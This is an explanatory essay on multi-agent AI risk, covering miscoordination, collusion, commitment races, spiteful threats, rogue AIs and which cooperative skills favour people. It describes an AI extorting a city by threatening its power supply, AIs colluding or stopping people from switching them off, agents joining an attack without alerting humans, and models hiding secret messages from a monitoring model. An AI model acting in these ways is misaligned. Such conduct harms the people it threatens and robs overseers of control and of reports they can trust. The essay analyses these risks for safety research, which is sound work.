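To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Together, the two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Both versions had the same goal, and a single message agreeing on a side would have been enough. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AIs get better at communicating, except when there is no time to talk.

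Their example of conflict comes from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which AI agents controlled eight simulated countries. All five language models escalated conflicts in some form, even though peaceful options were available, and arms races developed from neutral starting conditions. Agents that could prove their strength and bind themselves to a settlement would have had less reason to fight, because these abilities would address two of Fearon's explanations for war, private information and the inability to commit.

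To illustrate collusion, Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing programs from 2017. In local markets with two competitors, the programs increased the stations' margins over wholesale prices by 28%, which would raise a margin of 10 cents per litre to 12.8 cents. Hammond and colleagues think these results strongly suggest that the programs had learned to collude. If so, drivers would have been better off with programs that could not collude and kept undercutting each other.

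Greater general capability should also reduce miscoordination, but Hammond and colleagues warn that it may make conflict and collusion worse.

### The same commitment can carry a promise or a threat

Binding commitments can prevent conflict because they make promises believable, but they also make threats believable. Suppose an AI threatens to cut off a city's electricity unless people pay it 30. If it carried out the threat, people would lose 100 and the AI would lose 10. Once people refuse to pay, the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat, unless it wants a reputation for doing so. People can therefore refuse. But if the AI can bind itself to cut off the power automatically when it isn't paid, people have to choose between losing 30 and losing 100, so they pay.

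People could protect themselves by committing never to pay. If the AI knew this beforehand, it would have no reason to make the threat, which could only lose it 10. But if both sides commit before they learn what the other has done, the power goes off, and people lose 100 and the AI 10, although both would have preferred almost any deal. Each side has a reason to commit first, and Hammond and colleagues call this a "commitment race".

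Commitments that nobody can cancel are especially dangerous when they rest on a mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called "Dead Hand" to ensure a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. The system was meant to deter an attack, but it would have left little chance to stop a launch after a false alarm. Being able to intervene does not always prevent a disaster either. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

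Hammond and colleagues suggest restricting the commitments that AIs can make and designing AIs that can renegotiate them fairly. A commitment that a person can cancel is safer but less believable.

An AI that cannot make binding commitments may still carry out threats if it is spiteful, that is, if it values other agents' losses for their own sake. Suppose the AI in the example gains 0.2 for every 1 that people lose. Cutting off the power then gives it a net gain of 20 − 10 = 10, so its threat is believable without any commitment. Better bargaining skills would not remove this motive. Developers might be able to make spite less likely by avoiding training environments that reward it, even if they fail to give the AI the goals they intended.

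AIs may also become able to do serious damage before they become able to make promises that others can verify.

### Can cooperating AIs restrain a rogue?

Critics of a world with many AIs point out that it has more ways to go wrong than a world with one well-aligned AI. Trivedi and colleagues reply that a single AI is a single point of failure, because nothing is left to correct it if its alignment is slightly wrong.

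Suppose each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned. With one dominant AI, there is a 10% chance that it is misaligned. With ten equally strong AIs that succeed or fail independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one is misaligned, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that most of them are. Ten AIs are therefore safer if the aligned majority can restrain the others. This advantage disappears if all ten share the same flaw, as AIs from one developer might.

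In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) hope that cooperative AIs will "collectively domesticate egoistic or misaligned AIs". Their suggestions include reputation systems for AIs and training AIs to help strangers and return favours.

Cooperative skill matters here because the AIs could fail to stop a rogue even if they all wanted to. Suppose a rogue is four times as strong as each of ten other AIs, so at least five of them have to act together. Each would lose 20 if the rogue won and 5 by joining the fight. If an AI expects fewer than four others to join, it stays out because its help would be useless. If it expects five or more to join, it stays out because they can win without it. If nobody expects anyone else to act, nobody does, and each loses 20. AIs that can agree on which five will fight and how to share the losses avoid this.

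The ability to cooperate would let several AIs join a rogue AI, or stop people from switching AIs off. How they use it depends on their goals and on who they think threatens them. In the break-in at Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined the attack and none tried to alert a human.

Hendrycks and Mazeika say cooperative AI could partially help rein in weaponised AIs. They compare twelve areas of safety research and give cooperative AI their highest ratings for importance and neglect, but their lowest for tractability.

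### An AI that cannot trust its helpers

A lone optimiser might also hold back because it could not control the AIs it needed to build. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models a "jungle" economy in which stronger agents can take everything that weaker agents own. A paperclip-making AI starts with no strength and wants more resources. To become stronger, it has to build another AI that specialises in gaining power.

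The paperclip AI then faces the same problem with its helper that people face with AI. Gans says a control problem exists if three conditions hold:

1. The new AI has different interests from the agent that switches it on.
2. The new AI wants more resources than its creator and all agents no stronger than its creator own.
3. The new AI is stronger than its creator.

An AI that wants only power would use everything it seized to gain more power, leaving nothing for paperclips. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it never switches such a helper on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses a closely related problem, in which an AI has to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy, and compares this to the problem of royal succession.

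Gans's argument depends heavily on the assumption that AIs can improve only by building specialists. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly or solve the control problem with perfect confidence. Thompson likewise assumes an AI strong enough to control its sub-agents.

The paperclip AI might switch on a helper even if it were far from certain that the helper would obey. Suppose it can make 100 paperclips alone and 10,000 with an obedient helper, but none if the helper turns against it. If it maximises the expected number of paperclips, it will switch the helper on whenever the chance of obedience exceeds 1%. It could also use copies of itself, since helpers that share its goal would pose no control problem.

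Gans's model rules out coalitions, so it applies only to AIs that cannot make deals with each other. If the paperclip AI and its helper could sign a binding agreement to share what the helper seized, the paperclip AI would have much less reason to hold back. If Gans is right, an inability to cooperate protects people by keeping a lone optimiser weak. But it does not protect them from a person who deliberately builds an AI to seek power, which VoxEU's article describes as the greater risk.

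### Which cooperative skills favour people?

Developers can improve some cooperative skills without improving all of them. Some seem to help people much more than they help AIs act against people.

| Skill | Benefit to people | Benefit to AIs acting against people |
|---|---|---|
| Following human conventions, and asking when unsure | Fewer failures like the blocked ambulance | Small |
| Making promises that people can check and enforce | Safer trade with AIs | Small, since a plot needs promises that hold without people's help |
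| Helping people settle disputes and monitor agreements | Fewer conflicts between people | Moderate, since a mediator learns what each side wants and fears |
| Making binding threats | Some deterrence | Large |
| Verifying promises in ways only AIs can follow | Mostly indirect | Large |
| Hiding messages from people | Almost none | Large |

AIs may have an advantage over people as inspectors. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI could earn trust by committing itself to erase any private information it receives, whereas people cannot choose to forget. Two rival countries could let such an AI inspect their weapons, report only whether each had kept to a treaty, and then delete everything else it had seen. But both would have to be sure that it had deleted the information.

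The case against hidden communication is the clearest, since people have little to gain from messages they cannot read. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which one language model tried to send another a secret message inside ordinary text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, the older GPT-3.5 18%, and the much older GPT-2 never. The models did better when they shared background knowledge that the observer lacked. None of the models had been trained to hide messages, so leaving this skill out of training may not prevent it.

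The case for encouraging the skills at the top of the table is weaker, because it depends on AIs learning to cooperate well with people without becoming equally good at cooperating against them. An AI that learns to keep promises to people may also keep promises to other AIs, and one that learns to explain itself clearly to a customer can also explain a plot to an ally.
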